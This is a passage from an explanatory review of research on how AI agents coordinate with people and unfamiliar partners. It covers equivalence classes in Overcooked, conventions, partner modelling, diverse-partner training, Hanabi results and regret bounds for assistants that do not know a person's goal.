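2. After each of those best actions, and whatever the assistant may then observe, the two policies are again in the same valued class.

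The value of an action follows from the values one step later. Without discounting, it is

$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\big],$$

where h′ is the history after the assistant has taken action a and seen the result. The algorithm starts at the last step and groups the partner's possible actions there by best response and value. At each earlier step, it combines every action that the partner could take with every class of later behaviour, calculates the assistant's best actions and their value, and groups the combinations again.

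This saves a lot of work because the algorithm needs only one example from each class of later behaviour. The algorithm also finds the best responses. In a small cooking game, an older method for finding best responses did not finish within 30 minutes whenever the game had more than two steps.

### What two cooks need to know

The cooking game is a small version of Overcooked, a two-player video game that researchers often use to test cooperation. In the version that Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use, two cooks put three onions into a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup. The cooks have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. Lauffer and colleagues shortened the task to getting the right ingredients into the pots within 7 to 11 steps.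 They computed the classes for several kitchens, and for a separate signalling game:

| Game | Number of classes | What differs between the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in | 2 | Who fetches the onion and who the tomato |
| Schelling | 2 | Who uses the central square first |
| Cramped | 2 | Who collects the onions first |
| Coordination Ring | 1 | Nothing |
| Locked-in with a blocked view | 6 | Who fetches what, and when |
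| Signalling game | 3 | What the signal means, if anything |

In Locked-in, the cooks can turn but not walk, and the onion must go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. Each cook waits to see which vegetable the other takes, until one of them commits. In Schelling, both cooks want to deliver onions from a central square that has room for only one. Once one cook is standing there, the other's best response is clear.

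In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central island and need to get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. Surprisingly, Lauffer and colleagues found only one class here, so neither cook needs to know in advance which vegetable the other will fetch, which pot they will use or which way they will walk. Each can watch the other and adjust.

A cook needs to know more about a partner's plan when the two can't watch each other. When Lauffer and colleagues made the pot in Locked-in block the cooks' view, the number of classes rose from two to six. A cook then has to know who fetches which vegetable and whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6. If all the classes are equally likely, identifying the partner's class takes about 2.6 bits instead of 1.

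In the signalling game, one player sees one of two symbols and sends a 0 or a 1, and the other has to guess the symbol. The sender has four simple policies. Two of them use the signal as a code, with opposite meanings, so they belong to different classes. Of the other two, one always sends 0 and one always sends 1. Any guess is then right half the time, so both belong to the third class.

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that cooks in Overcooked need prior knowledge only when they must choose at the same time between good joint plans that don't fit together. In the payoff table, X would not need to know d if X could see Y's action before choosing. X could then play A after C or E, and B after D, and earn 1 against every policy of Y. A hidden action creates the same difficulty as a simultaneous one, because the partner has to respond without knowing what it was.

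An assistant can therefore sometimes check the current situation instead of relying on knowledge about a person. If it can see whether the kettle is full, it doesn't need to know that the person fills it every morning. This works only if checking takes little effort and the assistant gets the information before it has to act.

Lauffer and colleagues think the rarity of simultaneous choices explains why some AI agents cooperate fairly well with people in Overcooked without learning from human play. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion in *OvercookedV2*. They trained agents on more of the situations an unfamiliar partner might create, and found that most failures with new partners came from too little such experience, not from a difficult coordination problem. They concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners, and built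 a version in which such experience is not enough. Some of its kitchens require the partners to work out how to communicate while they play.

### Conventions

The classes in these games often correspond to conventions. A convention is one of several workable joint plans, and people follow it because they expect others to. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same. A newcomer needs to know which convention a group follows, but doesn't need to know why the group chose it or much about any of its members.

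To interpret signals, a listener has to know both which things the speaker distinguishes and which message stands for which thing. In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, Cope and McBurney (2025) study a game in which a speaker directs a listener to a goal on a grid. A speaker who gives directions such as "go up" needs only four messages, while one who names the goal needs a message for every square. Cope and McBurney put two codes in the same "strategic equivalence class" if relabelling the messages turns one into the other, which makes the two opposite codes in the signalling game equivalent. Lauffer and colleagues use the same term, but the two codes are not equivalent by their definition, because a guesser who mixes them up is always wrong.

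An observer can learn a convention from what people do after each message. Suppose the grid has four rows and four columns, and the listener moves right twice and up once after hearing "0011". If the listener took a shortest route, the goal must be in one of the two right-hand columns and one of the top three rows, which leaves 6 of the 16 squares. Further uses of the same message narrow the possibilities. Cope and McBurney's method assumes that the speaker and listener both act optimally, so a listener who wanders would mislead the observer.

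Partners who have never met can also do well if they independently arrive at compatible conventions. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. They gave each agent the rules of a game and asked it to write a program that would cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. The agent could test its program only by pairing it with copies of the same program.

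In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, partners must form a convention during play. Agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves averaged 145 there with their usual partners, but −81 with partners from other training runs. Programs written by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with copies of themselves and 172 with programs the same model had written independently. In all six kitchens that Chirra and colleagues tried, a coding agent got the best score with independently produced partners. Such partners are a weaker test than strangers, since separate runs of one model may share habits that other partners lack. Chirra and colleagues call success on this measure necessary but not sufficient.

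Chirra and colleagues also tested coding agents on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. Regular players often agree beforehand on how to interpret the hints. Given a written description of one such set of conventions, the agents wrote programs that cooperated with a bot following those conventions better than earlier methods did. The description contains nothing personal about any player. For an assistant joining a group with explicit rules, reading those rules may help more than studying the members' past behaviour.

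### How exact does the knowledge have to be?

An assistant can use Lauffer and colleagues' classes to find all its best responses, but it needs only one. If d is exactly 1/2 in the payoff table, A and B are both best responses for X, so X can treat this case like either of the others. X therefore needs to distinguish only two classes instead of three.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose two players each choose one of ten actions and earn 1 if they match. The best responses are the actions the partner plays most often, and any combination of the ten may be tied for most frequent. Grouping partners by their full set of best responses therefore gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 classes. But a player needs to know only one of the partner's most frequent actions to respond optimally, so ten policies, one for each action, are enough.

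*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines such a set. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner policy, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. In the matching game, the ten actions form a minimum coverage set. When there are infinitely many partner policies, finding the exact set is usually impossible, so Rahman and colleagues approximate it by training a limited number of policies.

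A class boundary also doesn't show how much X loses by choosing the wrong action. If d is 0.49, A earns X 0.51 and B earns 0.49, so choosing B loses only 0.02. X would need nearly 7,000 observations of Y to tell a d of 0.49 from one of 0.51 with 95% reliability. If d is either 0.1 or 0.9, a mistake loses 0.8, and three observations are enough to be right 97% of the time. In this game, the distinctions that are hard to learn also matter least. That isn't guaranteed in longer games, where two partners can behave identically until a rare moment when the difference between them greatly affects X's payoff.

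An assistant that is unsure of the class, however, may need more detail about people than one that knows it, because the possible classes and their probabilities may not be enough to determine the best reply. Suppose X thinks Y is equally likely to be either of two people. The first is in the class that calls for A, and the second, with d = 0.9, is in the class that calls for B. If the first person has d = 0, the average is 0.45 and X should play A. If the first person has d = 0.45, the average is 0.675 and X should play B. The first person's exact d therefore matters, though it wouldn't if X knew which person Y was. The valued classes don't solve this in general, because they record what the best responses earn but not what the other responses earn.

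The number of classes Lauffer and colleagues computed also depends on which partners they considered. For Schelling, Cramped and Coordination Ring, they included only partners in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each cook's action is the best one in every situation, given what the other cook will do. Their general algorithm is less restrictive, but it still considers only partners whose policy is a best response to something. A person's policy may not be, since people may forget the tomato or stop in the other cook's way. Including more kinds of partner can't reduce the number of classes and may well increase it. The single class in Coordination Ring therefore doesn't show that a cook can ignore how real people behave there.

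Exact computation is also limited to short games. The kitchen games that Lauffer and colleagues analysed last at most 11 steps, compared with 400 in Ni and colleagues' experiments. An assistant needs some approximation for realistic tasks.

### Smaller models of a partner

One way to approximate is to merge descriptions of a partner whenever confusing them would cost little. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, proposed such a test long before Lauffer and colleagues defined their classes. Let m and m′ be two models of a partner, and let U be the agent's expected payoff. The agent doesn't need a separate model m if

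$$U(\text{response to }m\mid m)-U(\text{response to }m'\mid m)\le\theta,$$

where θ is the largest loss that it accepts. The test compares one response to each model instead of all the best responses. With θ = 0.02, X can treat a partner with d = 0.49 like one with d = 0.51.

In Pynadath and Marsella's example, a school bully has to predict how a teacher will punish bullying. The method doesn't require a common interest, so an opponent can use it as well as an assistant. The bully describes the teacher by three weights, for how much the teacher cares about the bully, an onlooker and the victim. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 66 possible teachers. Many of them would behave identically, and merging those leaves 4 or 5, depending on the bully's own preferences. Merging the teachers whom the bully can mistake for one another without doing any worse leaves 2 to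 4.

Bullies differ in how much further the list can shrink. Pynadath and Marsella considered 66 types of bully, and 7 of them could treat all teachers alike at a loss of no more than 10%. Another type still needed four models of the teacher even if it accepted a loss of 25%. Which facts matter also depends on the bully's goals. A bully who cares only about hurting the victim doesn't need to know whether the teacher punishes bullies, but does need to know whether the teacher punishes onlookers, because an onlooker's laughter hurts the victim more.

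The test is flawed because mistaking one model for another can be harmless even when the reverse mistake is not. Suppose X plays A when d is 1/2. If X treats a partner with d = 1/2 as one with d = 0.9, it plays B and loses nothing, because B is also a best response to d = 1/2. If X treats a partner with d = 0.9 as one with d = 1/2, it plays A and loses 0.8. Pynadath and Marsella's algorithm goes through the models one at a time and keeps each model that it can't replace with one already on the list. If it starts with d = 0.9, it ends with one model, but if it starts with d = 1/2, it keeps both. The final list is therefore not always as short as possible, although Pynadath and Marsella state that it is.

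Another approach, influence-based abstraction, models only how a partner affects the agent's own part of the task. A waiter doesn't need to know how a cook prepares the food, but may need to know how long it will take. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) uses this example. Stefan Witwicki and Edmund Durfee developed an earlier form of the approach in 2010 for teams whose members affect one another only in limited ways.

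The agent first lists the variables that affect its own observations and rewards, such as whether a dish is ready. It then identifies the outside variables and actions, u, that directly affect something on this list. Finally, it works out how probable each u is at every step, given the part D of its local history that helps to predict u. Oliehoek and colleagues call these probabilities the influence, I(u | D). The agent can then predict its own next situation x′ from its current situation x and action a:

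$$\Pr(x'\mid x,D,a)=\sum_u \Pr(x'\mid x,a,u)\,I(u\mid D).$$

In one of their examples, a satellite can calculate a route for a Mars rover, but it also has to save its battery and may want to help other rovers. The rover can leave all this out of its model if it knows how likely the satellite is to send a route at each step. If the satellite starts a calculation with probability 0.4 and a calculation succeeds with probability 0.9, the rover only needs to know that a route will arrive with probability 0.36. A route stays available once it has arrived, so the rover can summarise the relevant history by recording when it arrived.

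Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an agent can find an exact best response from its local model and the influence alone. Two partner policies with the same influence therefore belong to the same strategic equivalence class. But policies in the same class can have different influences. A cook who takes 10 minutes and one who takes 11 have different influences, even if the waiter should do the same thing for both. Influence can therefore include details that the agent doesn't need for its current task, but the agent may be able to reuse it when its own task changes, without studying the partner again.

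Influence is often hard to calculate, because working out the exact probabilities requires knowing the partner's policy and reasoning about everything the agent's local model leaves out. Oliehoek and colleagues say that the method does not make every problem easier, although it works well for some kinds. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) examines how much an agent loses when its estimate of the influence is imperfect. The benefit of summarising also varies greatly between problems. In *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek summarised the earlier decisions of a whole team, which reduced about 4.8 million possibilities to 4,520 in one standard test problem but gave no reduction in another.

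Recent work tries to learn useful groups of partners instead of calculating them. Ni and colleagues first train a varied set of AI cooks, each with its own usual partner. They then measure how well the cooks do when they swap partners:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}.$$

Here J is the expected payoff, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are one pair of cooks, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are another. If each pair earns 100 and the mixed pairs earn 90 each, the similarity is 0.9. Ni and colleagues group similar pairs and train one policy for each group. During a game, their agent predicts what its partner intends to do next, picks the group that fits best and uses that group's policy.

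In a kitchen called Large Room, the method sorted ten pairs into three groups. It did at least as well as a single policy for all partners in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. Average results were similar with any number of groups from two to five. Ni and colleagues' agent normally distinguishes 44 intentions in its predictions, such as picking up an onion from a particular place, but it did only slightly worse with 11 or 6. They warn that with too coarse a description, the agent may confuse different strategies and pick the wrong policy.

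Their method comes without guarantees, but *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) shows when a related method can guarantee coordination with every rational partner. The method describes a partner by a coarse "opinion" instead of a full policy. The guarantee is possible exactly when the agent has a suitable rule for choosing its own opinion. After any history, and for any opinion that the partner may hold, the rule must leave the agent at least one action that works whichever rational action the partner takes. As with Lauffer and colleagues' equilibrium partners, the guarantee depends on the partner being rational. Ni and colleagues' experiments don't assume this, but all the partners in them were AI agents.

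## Do assistants work better with real people when they have learned from human behaviour?

People make mistakes, and a partner's mistakes are more of a problem than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent picks a move that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that would earn the pair 8 if its partner also chose well, but they get 1 when the partner doesn't. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself may be badly prepared for a human partner's mistakes.

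### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested whether learning from people helps in Overcooked, the game in which two cooks make soup together. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a program to imitate the players' moves (behaviour cloning). They then trained an agent to play well with this imitation. For comparison, they trained some agents with copies of themselves (self-play) and others in a group of three that learned together.

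Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. In some cases it did better with people than people did with one another.

The overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant after Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games that ended early or in which the participant did nothing or seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

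The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would wait for its soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks walk around a central island, they kept to one direction and bumped into the person repeatedly until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

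A slightly wrong model of human behaviour can also make an assistant worse. Carroll and colleagues built agents that planned ahead by predicting their partner's moves, and paired them with a simulated person. The agents did well when they had the exact model of that partner, but with a model learned from other people's games, they often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

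The main result has another possible explanation. The imitation of a person behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so the agent trained with it may have learned to handle more situations without learning anything specific to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they suggested testing it by training one agent in many different kitchens.

### Varied partners instead of human data

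Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried a different source of variety. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could develop its own habits, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. Then they trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 versions, a method they called fictitious co-play.

In their trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens, with partners in random order. Participants earned 10 cents per soup and an average bonus of $6.74, which comes to between three and four soups per game. Pairs with the fictitious co-play agent served significantly more soups overall than pairs with an agent trained on a human model. In each kitchen, the fictitious co-play agent did at least as well as every alternative. Participants also preferred it, although its lead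 in preference over the agent trained on a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

Training with unskilled partners helped the agent considerably. In longer games with a simulated person, the pair served 10.6 soups on average, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with just the fully trained partners. The number of training partners mattered less, with an average of 8.4 soups for 4 partners and 10.8 for 128. The unskilled partners may have helped partly because people spend much of the game standing still. Untrained agents do this too, but skilled self-play agents rarely do, so the unskilled partners gave the agent some practice with it.

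This shows that an agent can cooperate well with strangers in this game without having seen any human play, though human data may still be useful. Strouse and colleagues used a single human model, trained on 12,000 steps of play per kitchen compared with 18,000 in the earlier study, and they suggest that combining human-like and varied partners might work better still.

### Did the kitchens test coordination?

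Variety may work so well because, as Gessler and colleagues found, most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations. They trained ten agents by self-play, paired them with one another, and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued its self-play from these saved situations. It never trained with a different partner, so it couldn't learn anyone else's conventions.

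| Kitchen | Self-play: usual partner | Self-play: new partner | Wider practice: usual partner | Wider practice: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, wider practice nearly closed the gap between scores with usual partners and scores with new ones. In Coordination Ring, scores with new partners doubled, but a gap of 71 points remained. Some of the difficulty there may come from a real coordination problem, such as agreeing on which way to walk around the island.

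All the partners in the table were AI agents, and people create situations that such agents don't. When Gessler and colleagues played with the agents from the 2019 study, they found failures even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. If the human player left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some would stand in a corner, or pick up and put down the same onion. The agents they tried included those trained with a human model, so a few hours of recorded play had not covered everything people do.

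### Practising in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had suggested. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and trained an agent in them purely by self-play. They left out the five standard kitchens to use for testing.

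Eighty people then played in one of two standard kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent had never seen either kitchen, but it scored higher with people than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained there. It scored lower than E3T, a method in which an agent practises in the test kitchen with a partly random partner and learns to predict that partner's moves. But participants rated the agent trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think its tendency to get out of the way may have lowered its score, because it also adapted to people who were playing badly.

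Training in varied environments doesn't fully replace training with varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simple game with two goals, where two agents must go to the same one. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions still formed their own conventions. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

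Zhang and colleagues then trained an Overcooked agent with both kinds of variety, using six partners at different stages of training. In their trial, 73 people played with this agent and five others in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues used. The new agent scored highest, and participants rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

| Year | People | Kitchens | Highest score with people | Best rated by people |
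|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 | 5 | Trained with a human model | Not measured |
| 2021 | 114 | 5 | Varied partners | Varied partners |
| 2025 | 80 | 2 | E3T | Many kitchens |
| 2026 | 73 | 2 | Varied partners and many kitchens | Varied partners and many kitchens |

The 2026 trial didn't include E3T, so we don't know which of the two would score higher with people. More importantly, neither of the last two trials included an agent trained on human play, so the direct evidence comparing human data with artificial variety still comes mainly from the 2021 trial, which used a rather basic human model.

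Even so, none of the successful agents had any information about the particular person they played with. An agent that works well with varied partners seems not to need it in a game like this, where both cooks can see the whole kitchen and a mistake usually wastes only a few steps. If the agent wrongly predicts which way the person will walk, it can detect the error at once and step aside.

### What an agent can work out as it plays

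An agent that starts with no knowledge of a person can still learn something useful about them during the game. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. Without this training, it did worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

The agent's internal state reflected its partner's skill more accurately as the game went on. With people, this estimate loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent also used the estimate to decide what to do. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, since the partner would probably add another. If the partner was weak, it went to the other pot and completed a soup there itself. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent learned about its partner's broad skill rather than their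 particular intentions.

Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, reduce the description of a partner to a single number, τ, which measures how reliably they choose good moves. The probability that they choose move a is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\tau u(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\tau u(b)}},$$

where u(a) is the expected payoff of that move. If τ is 0, the partner moves at random. Suppose there are two moves and one is worth 1 more than the other. A partner with τ = 3 then picks the better move 95% of the time. If someone picks it 8 times out of 10, the best estimate of their τ is ln 4, or about 1.4.

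The agent makes this estimate from the current game alone and adjusts its play to match. In Overcooked, it scored 37.6% more than the previous best method when paired with an imitation of human play. Mahlau and colleagues didn't test it with real people, but the result suggests that a very small description of a partner can help a lot.

An agent could also reason about what its partner believes, but more of this reasoning isn't always better. Suppose two cooks each choose one of two pots at the same time and do well only if they choose different ones. The first kind of cook doesn't think about the partner and takes the top pot. The second kind expects a partner of the first kind and takes the bottom pot. The third kind expects a partner of the second kind and takes the top pot again. The third cook has reasoned furthest but chooses the same pot as the first. Two cooks of the second kind also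 choose the same pot, so the outcome depends on how far both cooks reason. If one cook can see the other's choice before choosing, neither needs to reason about beliefs.

Chirra and colleagues tested coding agents, whose programs often contained a model of the partner. Some programs signalled which convention they would follow, detected when the partner departed from it, and then tried to establish a new one. More capable language models wrote programs that cooperated better with independently written ones, provided that this was the stated aim. When the aim was instead the highest possible score with copies of the same program, the more capable models wrote more specialised programs, whose scores fell further with a different partner.

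### Where knowledge of people still pays

Varied practice works less well when one partner has information that the other can't see. In some OvercookedV2 kitchens, only one cook knows the recipe, and serving the wrong dish costs points. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents averaged 145 points with their usual partners but lost points with new ones. Gessler and colleagues also tried fictitious co-play there, and it averaged only 6 points with new partners. They acknowledge that a larger and more varied set of training partners might have helped.

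Results from the card game Hanabi show more clearly how much people's conventions matter. One agent trained without human data averaged 19.7 points out of 25 when it played with bots trained on records of human games, but only 5.2 with a bot that follows one written set of human conventions.

Chirra and colleagues paired the second bot with programs written by Claude Fable 5.1. The programs averaged 14.9 points when the model was given only the rules, and 20.3 when it was also given a description of the conventions. The bot averages 21.1 with a copy of itself, so the description closed most of the gap. The model could already recall most of the conventions when asked, so part of the gain may come from learning which ones to use. The description made little difference with the bots trained on human games. Two language models scored about a point higher with it, and two about a point lower.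 Knowing a group's conventions helps with people who follow them, so an assistant needs to know which group it is dealing with. Chirra and colleagues didn't test their programs with people, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective cooperation with humans.

Some human conventions are easier to guess than others because the signal resembles its meaning. Someone who wants three of something may hold up three fingers, and a stranger will probably understand. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, found that agents were better at discovering such signals if their neural networks processed the features of actions and observations together. These agents could coordinate with people without training on human data. An arbitrary code doesn't resemble its meaning, so an agent has to learn it from the people who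 use it.

Varied practice also can't teach an assistant what a person wants. Every agent in the kitchen trials was given the goal of delivering soup. Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed goal, and that it could produce a poor partner if the score doesn't match how people approach the task. The trials therefore show only that an agent can often do without information about a person's *plan*, not that it needs no information about the person.

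### How much data does it take to learn a group's conventions?

An agent that needs to learn from people may not have to imitate everything they do. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) studies an agent that watches members of a population play a repeated game with each other and must then cooperate with one of them. Each player's payoffs are private and may differ from the other players'.

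They assume that members of the population are *consistent* and *compatible*. A player is consistent if, over the whole game, they do nearly as well as the best single action would have done against the same moves by their partner. Players are compatible if any two of them reach a result about as good as some efficient equilibrium, one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. Consistent players aren't always compatible. Suppose both players earn 2 if they choose A, 1 if they choose B, and nothing if they differ. Two players who always choose B are consistent, because neither could gain by switching alone, but each earns half of what they would if both chose A.

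Loftin and colleagues prove that an agent still needs some data to cooperate, even when both assumptions hold. The members might begin every game with a set series of moves to show their partner what they want. If a newcomer gets the moves wrong, the members may play cautiously for the rest of the game.

The agent could learn to imitate the members completely, but the data this requires grows exponentially with the length of the game, because a member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two actions per player, each round has four possible outcomes, so a ten-round game has 349,525 situations in which a player might have to move.

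Loftin and colleagues prove that an agent needs far less data if the population is both consistent and compatible. The agent imitates a member only until the pair reaches a good arrangement, and then commits to its own part of that arrangement. A consistent partner will either keep to the arrangement or change to something that suits them better. If three rounds of imitation are enough, the agent has to learn what to do in only 21 situations.

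This saving depends on the population already cooperating well. Loftin and colleagues also prove that an agent can't learn to cooperate successfully from some consistent but incompatible populations, even with unlimited data. If the members always settle into poor arrangements, recordings of their behaviour don't show how to reach a good one.

Real people may not meet either condition exactly. The model uses repeated games with a fixed table of payoffs, which are much simpler than most tasks an assistant would help with. The recordings the agent learns from also have to show what both players wanted, along with their moves.

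## How much help is lost when the assistant does not know the goal?

Unlike the agents in the Overcooked trials, an assistant that offers shortcuts to folders on a computer may face a thousand possible goals without knowing which one the person has. It could ask, or it could start helping at once and learn the goal from what the person does. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that under certain conditions little help is lost this way.

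### A person with a hidden goal

In the hidden-goal model, a person and an assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the situation and everything the person does, and it knows the possible goals and how probable each one is. It can't see the person's goal, which stays the same until the task ends. The person follows a policy that depends on the situation and the goal.

The helper-action model is a special case. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant suggests one, for instance by opening a door or offering a shortcut. The person's goal determines which actions are acceptable in each situation. If the suggestion is acceptable, the person takes it and the pair earns 1. If not, the person takes an acceptable action instead and the pair earns 0 for that step.

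An assistant that knew the goal could make an acceptable suggestion every time, so the regret of an assistant that doesn't know the goal is the number of its suggestions that the person rejects.

Fern and Tadepalli analyse a simple rule in which the assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still possible. For each action, it adds up the original probabilities of the listed goals that make the action acceptable, and it suggests the action with the largest total. After the person acts, it removes every goal that doesn't fit what they did.

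The rule doesn't look ahead, and it ignores the person's habits, such as which of two equally good routes they usually take. The assistant needs to know only how probable each goal is and which actions are acceptable for that goal.

### Why each rejection halves what remains

Suppose the person rejects a suggestion and takes a different action. Let S be the total original probability of the goals on the list just before the suggestion, and let A be the part of S that belongs to goals for which the suggestion was acceptable. Let B be the probability of the listed goals for which the person's action is acceptable but the suggestion is not.

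No goal counts towards both A and B, so A + B is at most S. B is also at most A, because otherwise the assistant would have suggested the action that the person took. So B is at most S/2. Only the goals counted in B stay on the list, so each rejection at least halves the remaining probability.

The list starts with a total probability of 1, so after n rejections the total is at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal g is always on the list, which means that its own probability p(g) is also at most $2^{-n}$. The number of rejections is therefore at most $\log_2(1/p(g))$. Averaging over the goals gives

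$$\mathbb{E}[n]\le\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{1}{p(g)}=H,$$

which is the entropy of the goal.

If there are 1,024 equally likely folders, the entropy is 10 bits, so the person rejects at most 10 suggestions. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the task, so if the task takes 1,000 steps, the person accepts at least 990 suggestions.

If one folder instead has probability 0.9 and the other 1,023 share the remaining 0.1 equally, the entropy falls to about 1.5 bits. When the person wants the most likely folder, the assistant makes no mistakes, because it always suggests something that suits that folder. It makes at most 13 mistakes when they want any other folder.

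The entropy can still overstate the difficulty. Goals that make the same actions acceptable in every situation stay on the list or leave it together, so the proof also works if the assistant treats them as one goal. In the kettle example, tea, coffee and soup all require boiling the kettle, so the relevant entropy is 0.81 bits instead of 2. The expected number of rejections is even lower, at 0.25, because the person rejects the kettle only if they want salad.

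No assistant can avoid the loss entirely. Fern and Tadepalli consider a tree of folders in which each folder above the bottom level contains two others, and the bottom folders are the possible goals. If all goals are equally likely, any suggestion has a 50% chance of being wrong at each level. With 1,024 goals there are ten levels, so the best possible assistant expects 5 rejections. More generally, on some tasks every assistant has an expected loss of at least half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues still described the gap between this lower bound and the entropy as an open problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014).

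### What a wrong guess about the goals costs

The assistant may be mistaken about how probable the goals are. If it uses probabilities q instead of the true ones p, the halving argument limits the number of rejections to $\log_2(1/q(g))$. The average is then at most

$$H(p)+\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}.$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is zero if the two agree. For the person with a favourite folder, the bound works out as follows:

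| What the assistant believes | Entropy | Divergence | Bound on expected rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| All folders are equally likely | 1.47 | 8.53 | 10 |
| A different folder is the favourite | 1.47 | 11.85 | 13.32 |

An assistant that knows nothing about the person's habits can treat all folders as equally likely, and it then makes at most 10 mistakes whatever the person wants. Knowing the person's favourite folder greatly improves this guarantee, but believing in the wrong favourite makes the guarantee worse than it would be with no knowledge at all. If the assistant gives the true goal a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

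Knowing a person's habits matters more when they start many separate tasks. The bound applies to each task separately, so over 100 tasks it guarantees at most 1,000 rejections if the assistant doesn't know the person's favourite, and at most about 147 if it does.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the person is competent. If someone opens the wrong folder by mistake, the assistant may permanently rule out the true goal. It could lower the goal's probability instead, but then the halving argument would no longer apply.

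The person must also accept good help. Suppose two routes to a room are equally short, and someone always takes the left one out of habit. If the assistant opens the door on the right and the person ignores it, the assistant will wrongly conclude that they don't want anything that door leads to.

Finally, wrong suggestions must be harmless. If each one adds a loss of c, for instance in time spent undoing it, the same argument limits the expected loss to (1 + c)H. That limit is still reasonable when c is small, but not when a mistake deletes a file or can't be undone. If an assistant had to permanently save a document in one of 1,024 equally likely folders before the person did anything, it would almost always choose the wrong one.

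The assistant also needs a complete list of possible goals. Fern and colleagues saw no clear way to learn this list from observation, because the assistant never sees goals directly. They thought a designer could often write an incomplete but useful list.

Without the restrictions of the helper-action model, even working out the best policy can be infeasible. Fern and Tadepalli prove that the general hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No known method solves all such problems efficiently.

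The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person's hidden goal is to make one particular clause of a formula true. The person and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, with the person choosing at random. The assistant learns nothing about which clause matters until the end, so to be certain of success, it must be able to make every clause true whatever the person does. Deciding whether it can do this is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

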